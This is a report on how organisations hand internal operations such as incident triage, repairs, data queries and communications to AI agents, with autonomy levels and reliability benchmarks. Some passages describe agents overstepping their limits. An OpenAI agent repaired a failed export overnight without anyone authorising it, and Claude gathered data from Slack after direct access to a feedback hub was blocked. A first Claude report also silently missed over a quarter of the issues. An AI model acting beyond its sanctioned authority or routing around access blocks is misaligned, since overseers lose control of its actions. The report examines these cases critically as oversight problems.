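# Delegating critical internal operations to frontier AI models: reliability, oversight and recovery

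## What does it mean to delegate internal operations to a model?

Every large organisation depends on computer systems that people have to monitor, repair and change. Delegating internal operations to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) means giving it part of that work, such as reading alerts, finding out why a service has failed, restarting it, writing the change that repairs it, and telling colleagues what happened. At big software companies, this work falls under site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large software services running. Google started SRE more than twenty years ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

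Engineers automated a great deal of this work long before language models existed. The new part is software that picks its own steps.

### Agents, harnesses and scripts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, reads the result and adjusts its plan, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or reaches a point where a person has to decide something.

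A language model by itself only produces text. To restart a server, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University in Macau, describes the cycle that the harness runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the history so far and any relevant documents. The model replies, and its reply may include a request to use a tool, such as a log search. The harness checks the request against its permissions, runs the tool if they allow it and adds the result to the history. Then the model gets another turn. A sound harness also limits the number of turns, because the loop can otherwise run indefinitely. The sequence of steps in one task is called the agent's trajectory, and if the harness saves it, people can later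 reconstruct what the agent did.

Permissions apply to individual actions. In its own apps, Anthropic lets users mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so a user can let its model, Claude, read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. The same agent can also reach different data on a laptop inside a company network than on somebody's phone. An organisation therefore always delegates to a model with a particular set of tools and permissions, and Liu argues that anyone assessing a deployed agent should test the model and the harness together.

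With a fixed script, the author writes the steps beforehand and the computer performs them the same way every time. Google's published history of its automation treats this consistency as the chief value of automating well-understood procedures, since nobody does a job identically hundreds of times. The weakness is that a script still relies on its author's assumptions in situations the author didn't foresee. Google's engineers once set up a very large cluster of machines for Bigtable, a Google database, and left the first of each machine's twelve disks unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to wipe, and it erased the entire cluster at once. The data survived because there were copies elsewhere.

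An agent might have looked at the other eleven disks first, but nobody could have predicted whether it would. In *AI in SRE*, a post on Google's cloud blog, Malesevic and Heiser describe today's AI-based systems as "not always deterministic", and one of their design principles is that work conventional automation already does well can stay with conventional automation. That leaves agents with the cases nobody managed to script, which are the less predictable part of the job. According to Liu, many production systems combine the two approaches by scripting the overall sequence of stages and letting an agent choose its own steps within some of them.

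### One incident, from alert to written review

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated outage handled with Gemini CLI, a tool that lets engineers use Google's Gemini model from the command line. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas work for Google, which makes the tool. The example is good evidence of how an engineer and an agent divide the work, but it doesn't measure how often the agent is right.

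At eleven in the morning, monitoring software pages Medrano Llamas, the on-call engineer, who can be alerted at any hour when a system fails. Engineers in his group typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page. He would normally start opening dashboards to gather information, but an agent can do much of that before he sits down. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a Google white paper that shares its title with the blog post, describes a system called AI Alert that takes about two minutes to attach recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents to an alert, with links to the source data.

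The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is real, what is broken and whom it affects. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, treats this as a matter of judgement, because a fault that affects one user warrants a smaller response than a global outage. In the simulation, Gemini fetched the incident record, searched the logs for anomalies and looked for measurements that moved together. It then matched the symptoms to one of a fixed set of standard remedies, such as diverting traffic, returning to an earlier version, restarting or adding capacity.

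SREs try mitigation before diagnosis, which means they stop the harm before they repair the fault. Google compares this with the training of pilots, who learn to fly the aeroplane before they troubleshoot it in an emergency. Gemini proposed restarting the failing tasks and filled in the details of the command, and Medrano Llamas read the plan and approved it. The restart failed. Gemini examined the failure and found that no other job in the same group of machines was in trouble, which suggested that the fault was in the service's own program or configuration rather than in the machines.

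The next step was root-cause analysis, which means finding the fault that caused the symptoms. People do this by testing hypotheses against the evidence, or by changing the system in a controlled way and observing the result. Medrano Llamas directed Gemini to the folder containing the service's code. In under two minutes, it compared recent changes with the logs and identified a logic error in a recent configuration update.

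This stage is harder in real incidents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work keeping Anthropic's services running, Palcuie says models are superhuman at gathering signals but can't be trusted to tell cause from correlation. When Anthropic's servers lose a store of saved computation, they have to redo the work, so the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. When shown the graph, Claude attributes the problem to rising demand and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. His criticism carries some weight because he works for the company that makes the model.

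Medrano Llamas asked Gemini for a fix, and it wrote a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews before it goes in. The pull request reversed the faulty configuration and added a safeguard. He was still responsible for reviewing, approving and submitting it.

The last step is the postmortem, a blameless written review of what went wrong and what would prevent a repeat. Gemini assembled the timeline, drafted the document, suggested follow-up tasks and filed them with named owners. Palcuie likes handing over this chore too, but finds that the drafts name a single cause where there were several and lack the history only long-serving staff know. His team now has Claude mark each uncertain point with a to-do for a person, and doesn't treat a postmortem as official until people have cleared every to-do.

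Over the whole simulated incident, Medrano Llamas contributed an approval, a folder path, a request for a fix, a code review and a command to start the postmortem. He still made the decisions, but the agent did nearly all the typing and searching.

### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues try to measure how many of those decisions stay with a person. Their scale has five autonomy levels, from L0 to L4, based on which operational functions software performs and which a person performs.

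| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve the action | Carry it out | Resolve problems that take several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
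| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The white paper's table labels the approval column "Mitigate". The paper's text describes L0 as entirely human work, but the table assigns monitoring to software even at that level. The table seems more accurate, since automatic alerts existed long before AI agents.

In the simulated outage, an L1 agent would gather the evidence and suggest the restart, and Medrano Llamas would type the command himself. The demonstration is at L2, where he approves the restart and the agent executes it. At L3 the agent would restart the tasks without his approval and perhaps notify him, provided that Google had cleared it to do so for that well-defined kind of fault. The step from L2 to L3 is the hardest to justify because no person sees the action before it happens, and the white paper calls for much stronger proof of precision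 for that step.

If the restart fails, the problem goes back to a person on a strict reading of L3, because fixing it now takes more than a single bounded action. An L4 agent would try something else, check the effect, undo its step if that made matters worse, and continue until the service was stable. The distinction is less clear in actual systems. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to alerts, already forms a new plan when its first attempt does not clear the problem.

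AI Operator also has no single level. Papapanagiotou and colleagues run it at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. A level therefore describes an agent's authority over one class of action, and a company that reports "L3" tells outsiders little unless it names the class. The same number can also mean different things at different companies. On Palcuie's scale, which he adapted from one for self-driving cars, level 3 means that people and AI respond to an incident together, which could be L1 or L2 on Google's scale.

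### Reading, changing and undoing

The step from L1 to L2 is also where an agent begins to change a system instead of only reading it. AI Alert only reads, so it can mislead the engineer who relies on it but cannot itself take a service down, whereas AI Operator can. Liu reports that independently developed harnesses make the same distinction. They let an agent run several reads at once but control changes more tightly, because simultaneous changes leave a system in a state that nobody can reproduce and spoil the record of what happened. Reading can sometimes do harm too. Google warns that turning on detailed logging to investigate a slow service can make it even slower.

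The most important thing about a change is whether someone can reverse it. An engineer can usually reverse a traffic diversion or a configuration update, but not an email sent to a customer or the wiping of a disk that has no backup. Many actions fall somewhere in between. Google notes that installing a new program across a cluster can stop halfway when a network fails, leaving some machines with the new version but not yet running it, so that the cluster matches neither the old state nor the new one. An action's safety can also depend on the circumstances. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier working state, is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a configuration update.

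Irreversible actions appear to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and classed 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, as irreversible; 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying records by hand. The sample covers one company's customers and every kind of use, from editing code to trading, so it is a weak guide to work on live internal systems.

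An operation is critical if one wrong action could do wide damage, leave people little time to correct it, or be impossible to reverse. Engineers call the extent of possible damage the blast radius. Medrano Llamas's group runs the account management and security systems beneath all of Google's products, so a mistake there has an enormous blast radius and users feel it within minutes. Timing can also make a routine action critical. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of moving traffic away from one group of machines, which carries little risk on a quiet day but a lot when the region is at its busiest. A fixed list of dangerous commands would miss that difference, which is one reason limits on an agent's authority need to account for current conditions.

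Handing such work to an agent raises three questions: whether the agent does it correctly, whether anyone can tell, and whether someone can undo the damage if it doesn't. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The Bigtable wipe was a mistake, but it was easy to notice and the data could be recovered from copies. Someone may notice a mistaken email to a customer within the hour and still be unable to recall it. A postmortem that names the wrong cause is easy to correct, but the error can be hard to notice, and Palcuie says he has seen truth get lost when unchecked drafts spread through a company. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas want to feed past postmortems back into Gemini. If that happens, an error that nobody caught would influence the next investigation.

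The answers can also conflict. Google's engineers, drawing on experience in aviation and industry, warn that as automation takes over daily work, operators lose practice and their understanding of the system drifts from how it actually behaves. An agent that is nearly always right could leave staff less able to notice when it is wrong.

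## What have organisations handed over, and how do these systems work?

Most public information about agents in internal operations comes from the companies that run them, nearly all of which also sell the model or the tool. These companies describe in detail how the systems work but say little about how often they go wrong. Google grades some of its systems on its own autonomy scale. Other companies rarely grade theirs, so readers have to infer the level of autonomy from which actions still need human approval.

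### Monitoring at Amazon

An earlier OpenAI guide to how the company uses Codex, its coding agent, quotes a site reliability engineer who, when on call, pastes an error trace into Codex and asks where the relevant code is. There, a person collects the evidence and the model helps to read it. Newer monitoring agents collect the evidence themselves, and Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* gives the fullest description of one. Somarouthu's team at Amazon runs the system that carries requests from users of Kiro, the company's AI coding product, to the models that answer them. The triage agent runs on Kiro, so the post also promotes the product.

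Investigations start automatically. When an alarm fires, monitoring software opens a ticket. A dispatcher, a program that constantly monitors the ticket queues, then starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The agent begins with an index of 107 skills, each a written playbook for one situation, and opens the full text of a skill only when it matches the ticket. Somarouthu says that loading every runbook (written instructions for handling a known kind of failure) into the agent's standing instructions stops working at about the tenth runbook, because instructions for alarms that haven't fired fill up the limited text a model can work with at once.

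The agent then searches logs, past investigations and deployment records, and each result determines the next query. It hands routine searches to sub-agents on cheaper models. If the evidence is ambiguous, it puts the question to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. It posts a short diagnosis on the ticket, links each claim to the query that produced it, and puts the full working in a separate log. Early versions posted everything in threads that customers could see, and although the content was accurate, there was far too much of it.

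At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from a frontier model were stalling partway through. An agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had confirmed that the fault was affecting customers and ruled out several explanations, leaving either a production bug or a change in capacity. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and told the agent in one sentence which to pursue. Somarouthu reasonably counts this as a defensible diagnosis, but deciding between a bug and a capacity problem is a large part of an on-call engineer's job.

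A more impressive case came the week before. An alarm on another new model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. The agent matched every error to the record of where the request had gone, and found that 96.5 per cent of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers that carry the traffic. That suggested uneven quotas, and checking them exposed a hidden bug in an upstream system. An engineer could have done this by hand, but probably not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

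In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 investigations, or about eight a day, and the median investigation took 13.6 minutes. Reads made up 96.9 per cent of its tool calls. The monthly cost equals nine of Kiro's top-tier subscriptions. The agent is fast and cheap, but its accuracy can't be judged from these figures because Somarouthu doesn't give the share of the 250 diagnoses that proved correct.

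The agent is at L1 on Google's scale when it works with live systems. Every unattended session has read-only access by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Each credential lasts for one session and covers only the task that the agent declared. Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent has more freedom to draft changes. Engineers told it to stop asking permission before drafting code, since the later review is the approval. In the same week, they told it never to resolve a ticket. They concluded that each action needed its own rule instead of one autonomy setting for everything.

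The agent's later sessions also draw on records from earlier ones. When a session goes wrong, an engineer's correction goes into a store that every later session receives. Closed tickets go into a searchable archive. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new skill, which engineers review. These records speed up later investigations if they are correct. One outdated line in a reference document got into several tickets before a person caught it, and the team now responds to a bad session by finding and fixing the document that caused the mistake.

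The program that captured lessons for the store of corrections used to save whatever text was pending when a session ended. Interrupted sessions saved raw ticket comments, which later sessions treated as operational lessons. The team now checks the structure of each entry before saving it and prunes the store every night. The check will stop a stray comment, but a false lesson in the correct format would pass, so the engineers who curate the library still have to catch false lessons themselves.

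Much of the improvement came from basic procedures. Somarouthu says that requiring the agent to test rival explanations before it states a conclusion helped more than any model upgrade. Simple automated checks for arithmetic, alarm state and duplicates removed whole classes of error that reviewers had been catching. The team also keeps a shared record of escalations, so that ten agents looking at the same incident file one ticket with the upstream team instead of ten.

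### Monitoring at Google

Google splits this work among several systems, and one of them, Detectr, can find an outage when no alarm has fired. Conventional alerts cover failures that somebody anticipated. Detectr uses Gemini to read what users write on social media, in support requests and on product forums. It discards irrelevant posts, groups the rest into possible outages, drops the noisy groups and writes a structured report for the responsible team. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues claim that it has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours. Any such total depends on an estimate of how long each outage would have lasted without Detectr, and they don't explain how they made that estimate. Google doesn't assign Detectr a level, but Detectr only reports outages, which puts it at L1 at most.

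Google is also changing how it triggers alerts. Fixed thresholds suit services that everyone uses in the same way, but cloud customers' usage varies. Malesevic and Heiser describe agents that collect signals and pass them to a forecasting model, which raises an alert when behaviour departs from its usual pattern. Other agents group the alerts and add context before a person sees them.

AI Alert attaches that context and saves time by querying monitoring systems, logs, change records and service dependency maps in parallel. Its designers want it to supply verifiable facts more than conclusions. Incident Hypothesis goes further by giving the on-call engineer one credible lead and suggesting ways to check it. Software retrieves relevant playbooks, logs and similar past incidents, and a language model uses them to produce the lead. Google places Incident Hypothesis at L1 because a person still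 decides and acts.

Google compared incidents with and without Incident Hypothesis and found that average time to mitigation was 10 per cent lower with it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a much larger reduction, about 44 per cent, for Investigation Dashboards, a related tool that assembles a page of evidence for each incident and runs more than a hundred automated symptom checks written by product teams. The 10 per cent figure is better evidence because they describe a controlled comparison, although they omit the number of incidents. The 44 per cent figure covers only "supported incidents", which may well be the kinds that were easier to fix. They also report that automated detection raised the number of findings by 195 per cent, but that figure counts all findings, whether or not they were correct.

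AI Operator goes further than any of these because it can act. When an alert arrives, its harness runs several investigations at once, guided by written examples of how experienced engineers handled similar incidents. It can also use readings from conventional monitoring tools and skills that describe how to apply a particular remedy. It then infers a likely cause and picks a mitigation. It can't execute the change itself, so a separate control plane called Actus checks each request and carries it out. AI Operator then waits a set period to check whether the alert clears.

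An engineer can follow the agent's reasoning on screen and comment at any step. If the agent can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it passes the incident to a person and posts its whole investigation so they don't have to start again. Its designers keep the text used at each step to a minimum because a model can lose track of a long investigation or start making things up. Amazon's team found a similar limit, and says long investigations fail mainly because the model runs out of room for text.

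AI Operator is the clearest published case of an agent that changes live systems without approval, because it handles minor incidents at L3. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't give the share it resolved or the share in which it acted alone. They show one run in which it diagnosed the fault correctly and another in which it got the cause wrong and failed to fix the problem. After the failure, another model wrote a critique and filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent. Google deserves credit for including the failure, but two runs out of thousands aren't enough to show how typical either was.

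### Internal communications

Google's autonomy scale covers changes to live systems but not messages to people. For messages, the closest equivalent to approval is having a person read the text before the audience sees it.

During an incident at Google, agents follow and summarise the responders' chat rooms, video calls and tracking documents. They also prepare the handoff document when one engineer takes over from another, and draft the postmortem afterwards. These drafts go to colleagues who know the incident and can correct them. Malesevic and Heiser add that agents manage internal and external incident communications. They don't specify whether anyone approves an external message before it goes out, which matters because Google can't take back a statement that customers have read.

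OpenAI uses agents heavily to answer colleagues' questions. Emma Tang, who heads the company's data platform team, told Every, an online publication, that her group built a bot in the workplace chat service Slack to handle a constant stream of requests, such as which permission someone needs to update a table, or whether someone can look at a failed pipeline (a chain of programs that processes data). According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, which draws on an interview with Tang, the bot settles the easy questions and the on-call engineer hands the rest to Codex with little explanation. Codex then investigates, finds a fix and applies it, subject to the engineer's review and approval.

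That is roughly L2, provided the approval comes before the fix takes effect, which is unclear from the article. A ticket used to take an engineer a few hours, and now one engineer can dispatch around a hundred fixes a day. Over an eight-hour day, that allows less than five minutes per fix, including review, which is surely enough for some. But the figure comes from Tang, and it counts the fixes dispatched without showing how many were sound.

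A different team at OpenAI built a system that answers staff questions about company policy. In StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*, Vassallo, the engineering manager responsible, says he came to appreciate it during open enrolment, the period when American employees choose their benefits. He watched colleagues use it to make decisions about health cover and calls it "really, really accurate", but gives no figure. No specialist checks the system's answers before employees act on them, and somebody who picks the wrong health plan may have to keep it until the next enrolment. An engineer would still call the system L1 and think it safe, because it only answers questions.

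Vassallo's team examines tools more closely as they spread. Human-resources staff and recruiters at OpenAI now build their own dashboards with AI, which he encourages. Before a tool moves from one team to the whole company, it has to pass a review of its security, hosting and documentation, and someone has to take responsibility for fixing it. One tool, which helps engineers draft performance reviews, needed access to the system that holds those reviews. The staff intranet is reachable from the public internet, so the team built a separate service to keep the intranet and the review system apart.

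Anthropic already used Claude in its own chat channels before offering the tool to customers, and *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes the customer version. People mention Claude in a Slack channel as they would a colleague, and it works on the task with the tools an administrator has connected to that channel. Everyone in the channel shares one Claude and can see what it is doing. Its memory stays within the channels that the administrator sets, so a Claude set up for sales doesn't share its memory with one set up for engineering. If a setting called ambient behaviour is switched on, Claude also posts without being asked, for example to follow up on a thread that has gone quiet.

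Peng and Zhao (2026), who work on Anthropic's data team, report in *Self-service data analytics in Slack* that Claude answered more than 75 per cent of the questions posted in one of the team's channels over a month, typically within a minute or two. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, and they explain how an answer can mislead. Someone who reads a dashboard can see the trend and notice a number that looks odd, but someone who asks in Slack may receive a single number and accept it. Definitions in Anthropic's data can also change several times a day, so Claude would confidently give wrong answers if it relied on last week's instructions. The team therefore has Claude reread its skill files in every conversation and prints any open data-quality warning with the answer.

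The same tool does some monitoring. When a data pipeline fails, Claude starts to investigate, drafts a repair and alerts the person on call. It also checks possible explanations when an important business metric changes unexpectedly, and it noticed that the settings of one recent experiment had changed partway through. In one L2 case that Peng and Zhao describe, an employee asked whether a dashboard covered a new category of usage. Claude confirmed that it didn't, drafted the change, waited for a data scientist to approve it, then merged the change and refreshed the dashboard.

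Reports compiled from chat are harder to check. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes how Steph Soderborg, who works in product operations, asked Claude for every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. Claude read the incident, escalation, support and feedback channels for about 50 minutes and listed 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones, each with a link to its source. When Soderborg asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. The first report had therefore missed more than a quarter of the issues Claude eventually found. A reader could not have seen this from the report, because the links only help with checking the issues it lists.

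On another task, Soderborg wanted a list of everyone who had requested a certain feature for a customer. The company's feedback hub blocked Claude's direct access, so Claude collected the hub's items from Slack messages that referred to them. Claude did no harm and read only channels it was allowed to. Still, blocking an agent from a system evidently doesn't keep it from seeing the contents if people discuss them somewhere the agent can read.

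Anthropic's lawyers review every blog post, email and web page before publication, and Claude now reviews each one first. It flags unsupported claims, checks facts against internal documents and the web, and works with the marketer to resolve what it can, then calls in a lawyer for issues that still need sign-off. Todorova reports that the time per item fell from a day or more to 30 minutes. The description suggests that a document might be published without a lawyer reading it if Claude finds nothing to flag, which would be closer to L3 than L2, although Todorova doesn't say this explicitly. The lawyer who set up the system also has Claude propose changes to its own instructions each Friday, and she approves them.

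Organisations have handed other office work to agents. At OpenAI, Codex investigates billing complaints and checks whether new employees still have ties to a competitor, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by NDTV. An employee confirms the results of the billing investigations, which keeps the agent at L1 for that task. At Google, an agent compares suppliers' invoices with their contracts, and the department head says his staff can review five times as many as before.

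### Software workflows

One night a data export failed at OpenAI, and an agent running on a researcher's laptop posted about it in Slack. The researcher and James Katz, the infrastructure engineer on call, were both asleep. The agent already had access to the internal tools it needed, so it kept working while it waited for a reply, describing each attempt in the thread and changing its approach whenever it got stuck. By morning the researcher had the data. The publication Every reconstructed the episode from interviews at the company, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked it.

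On that job, the agent behaved like an L4 system, since it worked through several failed attempts without human involvement. A failed export is much less serious than a global outage, and the article doesn't include details of what the agent changed. But nobody seems to have decided beforehand that this agent should repair exports at night. It had the necessary access, and the two people who might have objected were asleep when the problem came up.

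Katz's team had meanwhile created a skill that lets approved staff request an export in plain language instead of SQL, the usual language for database queries. It began as an experiment, but within a couple of weeks it accounted for more than half of all use of the export system, and the team had to hurry to write guidance for parts of the system that nobody had documented.

OpenAI's data analytics agent is a larger and more deliberate project. According to VentureBeat, two engineers built it in three months, and AI wrote 70 per cent of the code. Its main difficulty is choosing the right data. Two tables can look nearly identical although only one includes people who haven't logged in, and an analyst who picks the wrong table gets a plausible but wrong number. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) explains how the agent avoids this. Every day, a program combines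 each table's structure and usage history with notes from people who know the table and a description that Codex writes from the code that produces it. When someone asks a question, the agent retrieves the most relevant of these combined descriptions, writes a query, runs it and examines the result. If the query returns no rows, for instance, the agent looks for the mistake and tries again. Its reply states its assumptions and links to the underlying results.

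The agent also reads company documents and chat, which can change its answer. When asked why use of one product feature had dipped in December, it traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun in November. People were still using the feature, but the company had stopped counting them properly. The agent can also save corrections for next time, after asking the user.

Simplicity seems to have helped. The team first connected the model to about 40 tools, and it kept choosing the wrong one when several did similar jobs. ByteByteGo reports that cutting the number to about 13 solved this. Step-by-step instructions made answers worse, so the team now gives the agent a goal and lets it choose the steps.

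OpenAI and Anthropic set such an agent's permissions differently. OpenAI's agent inherits the permissions of the person asking, so it can't show employees a table they couldn't open themselves. At Anthropic, Claude queries the data through its own account, and everyone in a channel can ask about anything that account can read. Peng and Zhao therefore treat adding Claude to a channel as granting access, and the data team controls the list of channels. Both agents mainly read and report, which is L1 work.

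The publication Every reports that more than 5,000 OpenAI employees use the data agent, while VentureBeat reports 4,000. Two other sources count users of the whole data platform. Xu and colleagues reported more than 3,500 internal users in January 2026, and ByteByteGo gives both about 4,000 and 5,500 in the same article. Either almost everyone who works with the company's data now uses the agent, or at least one source has confused agent users with platform users.

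Tang's team has handed over one job entirely. OpenAI maintains modified versions of more than a dozen open-source programs, and each new patch must pass tests that can run for days before it goes live. An engineer used to watch over every release, but now an agent built on Codex runs the tests, diagnoses failures, rolls the patch out to production and tells the team afterwards. Tang told ByteByteGo that the agent had run for three to four months with no human involvement and no incident. This is at least L3, on software the rest of the company depends on. The claim is more striking than any Google makes for AI Operator, but it is one manager's statement, without a count of releases or of the failures the agent had to diagnose.

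The team moved 90,000 tables from one cloud provider to another in about two months, using both Codex and a separate system it built. Codex wrote the small, repetitive code changes that hundreds of thousands of programs needed, and Codex skills tested them. The separate system put the changes in the right order and kept the data consistent while programs ran on both clouds. A single mistake in that part of the work could have fed old data to everything downstream.

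An extreme case is a product that OpenAI's staff built without writing any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the project, which began with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, all written by Codex, including tests, documentation and release tools. Three engineers, later seven, had steered about 1,500 pull requests through. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but this is a guess because they didn't build a hand-written version for comparison.

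An engineer on the project describes a task, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. Codex then requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and repeats this until they approve the change. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own. Given one instruction, Codex can reproduce a bug, record a video of it, write a fix, record a second video showing the fix working, and merge it. It involves a person only when the work requires human judgement. This arrangement is L3, and in places L4, for changes to this codebase.

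The engineers spend their time on the environment Codex works in. They started with one enormous instruction file, but it went out of date and left too little room for the task, so they replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Automated checks enforce strict rules about which parts of the program may depend on which. Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up the results. Background agents now do this continuously. Lopopolo cautions that the approach depends on heavy investment in this particular codebase, and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a program will remain over years.

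OpenAI treats its shared systems differently. Proposed changes to its data agent come from across the company. An automated Codex reviewer examines each one, and people still look at every pull request, paying most attention to the large or risky ones. The biggest changes may get more than a dozen extra agents. The difference in policy probably has more to do with the potential damage than with any difference in the model, since a bad change to shared infrastructure can stop the whole company, while one to a new internal product annoys its users.

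Accounts differ on how much authority Anthropic has handed to Claude Tag. Anthropic states that its internal version of the tool creates 65 per cent of the product team's code, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that it approves and incorporates 65 per cent of the team's code changes. A person can still review code that an agent writes, but an agent that approves most of the changes has taken over the reviewer's job. Anthropic's wording is the safer guide, and it fits the data team's example, in which a person approved the change before Claude merged it.

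### How far adoption has spread

At OpenAI, adoption was already high in late 2025. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, reports figures from the company's head of developer experience: more than 92 per cent of technical staff used Codex, Codex reviewed every internal pull request, and engineers who used it merged about 70 per cent more pull requests. The last figure is hard to interpret because, if the comparison was with colleagues who didn't use Codex, that group was under 8 per cent of the technical staff and probably unusual in other ways.

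Use elsewhere is much patchier. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of Codex and ChatGPT up to June 2026 and found that the number of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January. It also measured output in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Type of account | Users active on Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
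|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The 17.3 per cent is a share of people who use ChatGPT or Codex through an employer's account. It excludes employees who use neither and everyone whose company runs agents from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, so the share of all employees who use agents at work could be higher or lower. The paper's authors are all OpenAI employees or did the work as its paid contractors, and the data are the company's own.

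Within these organisations, a small number of heavy users account for most of the activity. The average engineer produced 26.8 per cent of their output through Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3 per cent of all engineers' combined output. For the average person in a legal role, the share was 1.9 per cent. Software work dominates everywhere, and "engineering operations" was the largest category of use in the breakdown by job title, both at OpenAI and outside. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort the requests so that researchers didn't read them.

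Staff at OpenAI also run more agents at once than outside users do. In one week in June, 28.6 per cent of them had five or more running at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users in outside organisations never had two. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. The heaviest 1 per cent had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only with several agents running in parallel.

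In January 2026, lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI barely used Codex. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their output, and within another month about 75 per cent. Johnston and colleagues call OpenAI an unusually favourable setting, since its staff know the models well, face no limits on use and had training sessions during those same months. They suggest that other organisations may still follow a similar path once limits on knowledge, access and training are removed. That is plausible for writing code and answering questions, but less obvious for running live systems, where the harm from one wrong action may hold a company back more than any lack of training.

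## How reliable are the models at this work?

Companies that run these agents mostly publish how many tasks the agents complete and how quickly. Amazon's team, for instance, gave the number and speed of its agent's investigations but not the share that were correct. Accuracy is hard to measure on real incidents because engineers often settle on an explanation that nobody later confirms. Researchers therefore break a system on purpose, so that they know the cause before the agent starts.

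*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had agents diagnose recorded incidents of this kind. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 complete trajectories to see how agents reach a diagnosis. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair running systems, and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) kept adding faults while an agent tried to keep up. None of these researchers lists an employer whose model they tested, so their results are more independent than the companies' accounts of their own systems.

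| Study | What the agent has to do | Test cases | Models | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Name the faulty component and the type of fault | 754 recorded incidents | Eleven, including GPT-5 and GLM-5.1 | 78% on a small system, 68% on a larger one |
| Lu and colleagues | Name the service at fault | 500 recorded incidents | Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Fu and colleagues | Repair a live system so that it stays repaired | 20 tasks, 3,000 trials | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 59%, averaged over reasoning settings |
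| Tian and colleagues | Find and repair faults that keep arriving | About 60 faults per run | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 points out of 100 |

The scores in the table measure different things and come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, agents are clearly better at identifying faults than at fixing them.

### Naming the fault

Wang and colleagues used two demonstration programs, an online shop made of 11 small services and a train-booking system made of 41. Both ran on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of machines. The team introduced 57 kinds of fault, from a wrong port number to a memory leak, and confirmed that each produced symptoms. Then they recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned. An agent queries these recordings instead of a live system, so every agent faces the same incident but still has to decide where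 to look.

GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop, at 78 per cent, and GPT-5 scored highest on the booking system, at 68 per cent. But GPT-5 diagnosed none of the hard faults in the booking system, compared with 88 per cent of the easy ones and 89 per cent of the medium ones. The hard faults were problems such as slow networks and overloaded processors, which can leave every service looking healthy. The best model on these faults diagnosed 29 per cent of them. A company that looked only at GPT-5's overall score would not know that it had failed to diagnose any of the hard faults.

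Models also misidentified the faulty component. When a shared database fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it, so an agent may correctly recognise a database fault but attribute it to a service that only logged the errors.

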